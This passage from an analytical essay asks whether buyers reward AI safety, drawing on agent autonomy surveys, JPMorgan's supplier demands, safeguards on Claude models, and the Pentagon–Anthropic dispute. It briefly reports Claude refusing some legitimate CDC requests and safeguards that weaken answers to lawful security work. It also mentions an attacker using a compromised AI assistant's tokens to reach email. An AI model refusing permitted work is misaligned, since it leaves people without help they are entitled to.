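One response is to let agents do less on their own. VentureBeat asked companies that deploy autonomous agents whether they let some changes go into live systems after passing automated tests, without human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. The share doing or preparing to do this fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). Such a big drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered,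 and the figure combines current practice with plans.

If the drop is real, vendors could earn more from safer agents without raising prices. Some vendors charge for each case an agent completes. If a retailer lets one agent settle 9,000 of its 10,000 monthly refund requests alone but trusts another with only 6,000, the first agent's vendor earns $3,000 more a month at $1 a case. This would reward reliability that customers can see for themselves, but it wouldn't help a vendor whose customers put every agent under the same restrictions.

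### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

Some buyers are big enough to demand changes before anything goes wrong. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers* (Alger, 2025) quotes his warning that software sold over the internet was "creating a substantial vulnerability that is weakening the global economic system". Opet asked suppliers to put security ahead of releasing new features quickly, and to provide continuous evidence that their controls worked instead of relying on yearly compliance checks.

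Opet was especially worried about tokens. He gave the example of an AI calendar assistant with access to a company's email. An attacker who broke into the assistant could also get into the email. Four months later, the thieves who had broken into Salesloft used Drift's tokens in the same way. Although JPMorgan had described the danger publicly, hundreds of companies still had such connections in place.

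JPMorganChase has stronger ways to influence its suppliers than a letter. Opet wrote that the bank had cut off some suppliers after they were compromised. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), revised in December 2025, also sets out security requirements for its suppliers. In September 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a common list of security controls that online software should offer its customers. The list fits what Opet had asked for, although the letter may not have prompted it. It is also unclear how many suppliers changed their products, or how many lost the bank's business because they didn't.

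Whether small buyers benefit depends on what the large buyer asks for. If a bank makes a vendor replace permanent tokens with ones that expire after an hour, small retailers will probably get the same change. They get nothing if the bank instead negotiates the right to inspect the vendor, a higher liability cap or a separate copy of the software.

Large buyers also ask for the protections they need themselves. JPMorgan has a strong reason to stop a supplier's agent from leaking account details, but less reason to find out whether a refund agent talks shoppers out of valid claims. So small companies should benefit most when large buyers get security flaws fixed in software they both use.

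### When safety costs the buyer something

A customer gives up little when its vendor fixes a flaw like EchoLeak. Other safety measures make a product less useful, at least for some purposes, and often protect people other than the customer.

#### Safeguards against misuse

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A company seeking help with legitimate security work could therefore get a worse answer than Fable 5 could give.

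Anthropic's customers don't seem to have left in large numbers over the safeguards. Fortune reported in November that the company's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, the first full quarter after the launch. Revenue had grown about 144% the quarter before, but no evidence links the slowdown to the safeguards.

Most customers probably lost little from the safeguards. If 2% of a company's requests are diverted to a weaker model whose answers are worth a fifth less, the company loses 0.4% of the product's value. Customers will still buy a model with these safeguards if it is even slightly better at everything else. In that case, buyers tolerate the safeguards but don't pay extra for them, and the vendor can keep them without losing sales only while its model is ahead.

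Vendors can also reduce the burden of safety restrictions on customers with a good reason to need an exception. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then adapted the service to the agency's work. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

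The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. By early December the model led one broad ranking of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Kimi's success suggests that a developer can remove some dangerous ability without ruining the product. It doesn't show that customers prefer the safer version, because they apparently couldn't choose an unfiltered one. A company that tests its own defences might have preferred the version that scored 90.5%.

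#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a very large customer, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), left Anthropic over a safety measure. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting and held high-level FedRAMP approval, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

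That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI would make possible. These were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

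At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He added that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

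The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court hadn't decided by 20 November, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

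Anthropic has probably lost the Pentagon as a customer, whatever the courts decide. Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The department said in June that it was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude (MeriTalk), and it planned to finish by 30 September (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*).

Only part of the harm to Anthropic came from the market, although the dispute is often described as a market punishing safety. Any customer may choose a vendor with fewer restrictions. For Anthropic, that meant losing an agreement worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of its annualised revenue in May. The sanctions were a far bigger threat, and they went beyond what an ordinary buyer can do, since it can't order its suppliers to stop dealing with a vendor. Anthropic told the court that the sanctions could reduce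 its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

The sanctions affected the wider market. More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection. These customers were reacting to political risk rather than to any problem they had found with Claude.

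The Pentagon could test models, had vetted the vendor and was free to switch, so it met the conditions that most buyers don't. It still had little reason to accept Anthropic's limits, because they mainly protected other people. The limit on surveillance protected Americans whom the department might watch, and removed an option the department wanted to keep. The limit on autonomous weapons is less clear-cut, because a weapon that misfires can kill the department's own soldiers. On that limit, Anthropic and the department disagreed about who should judge whether the technology was ready.

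### Does Anthropic's growth prove that safety sells?

Anthropic talks about safety more than its main competitors, and its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Some people conclude that customers are rewarding it for safety. InterCapital, an investment firm, argues that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check a vendor's governance before signing.

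This is plausible for some customers, but InterCapital gives no data on why they chose Claude, and the Pentagon is a counterexample in defence. At most, Anthropic's growth shows that a company can invest heavily in safety and still succeed. Its investment in safety doesn't show that customers pay for safety either, because Anthropic might do the same work at a loss. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI.

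Coding ability is the strongest rival explanation. The Menlo Ventures survey put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023, and its share of spending on coding at 54% (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate Anthropic's share of coding more than its share of other uses. PitchBook (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Programmers can check within minutes whether code works, so a vendor gets credit for good code much sooner than for preventing a rare breach.

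The timing also suggests that coding, more than safety, drove Anthropic's growth. Anthropic has presented itself as a safety company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, but its share of enterprise spending was only 12% in 2023 and then more than tripled. Its reputation for safety hardly changed, so that reputation can't by itself explain the increase. Safety could be the main cause only if buyers started caring about it much more over the same period.

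Coding probably explains only part of Anthropic's lead. PitchBook put the annual revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at $2.5 billion and growing, about a twentieth of Anthropic's $47 billion total. Many companies also use Claude for programming through other products, so coding's true share must be higher. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic also sells through the big cloud providers, so a company can often buy Claude under a contract it already has.

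Other data could separate these explanations better than total revenue does:

| What to look at | If safety is winning sales | If coding is winning sales |
|---|---|---|
| New customers after a rival overtakes Claude at coding | Banks and hospitals still tend to choose Claude | New customers of every kind choose the rival |
| Work other than programming | Claude leads there too, especially in regulated industries | Its lead mostly disappears |
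| Models of equal ability | Buyers pay more for Claude | Buyers choose the cheaper model |
| Bad safety news about Anthropic | Cautious customers delay or cut their purchases | Sales hardly change |

There should be frequent chances to make the first comparison, because a developer rarely has the best model for the price for more than a few months. The comparison has to use new customers, since existing ones may stay only because switching is expensive. METR's critical review in October 2026 would be a good event to study for the last comparison, if Anthropic published its sales by industry and month.

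Even this evidence would leave some overlap between safety and capability. An agent that deletes fewer files by mistake is both safer and better at programming, and research meant to make models safer may help with both. A customer who says that Claude "just works" could be rewarding safety research without knowing it. This reward wouldn't extend to safety work that doesn't affect everyday use, such as checking for hidden aims.

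Anthropic could test the argument directly by showing a random half of its prospective customers an outside assessment of its safety, keeping the price and sales pitch the same, and comparing how many in each half buy. To reliably detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share that buy, it would need about 1,500 companies in each group. That is feasible for a company of its size, and the result would be much stronger evidence than revenue growth.
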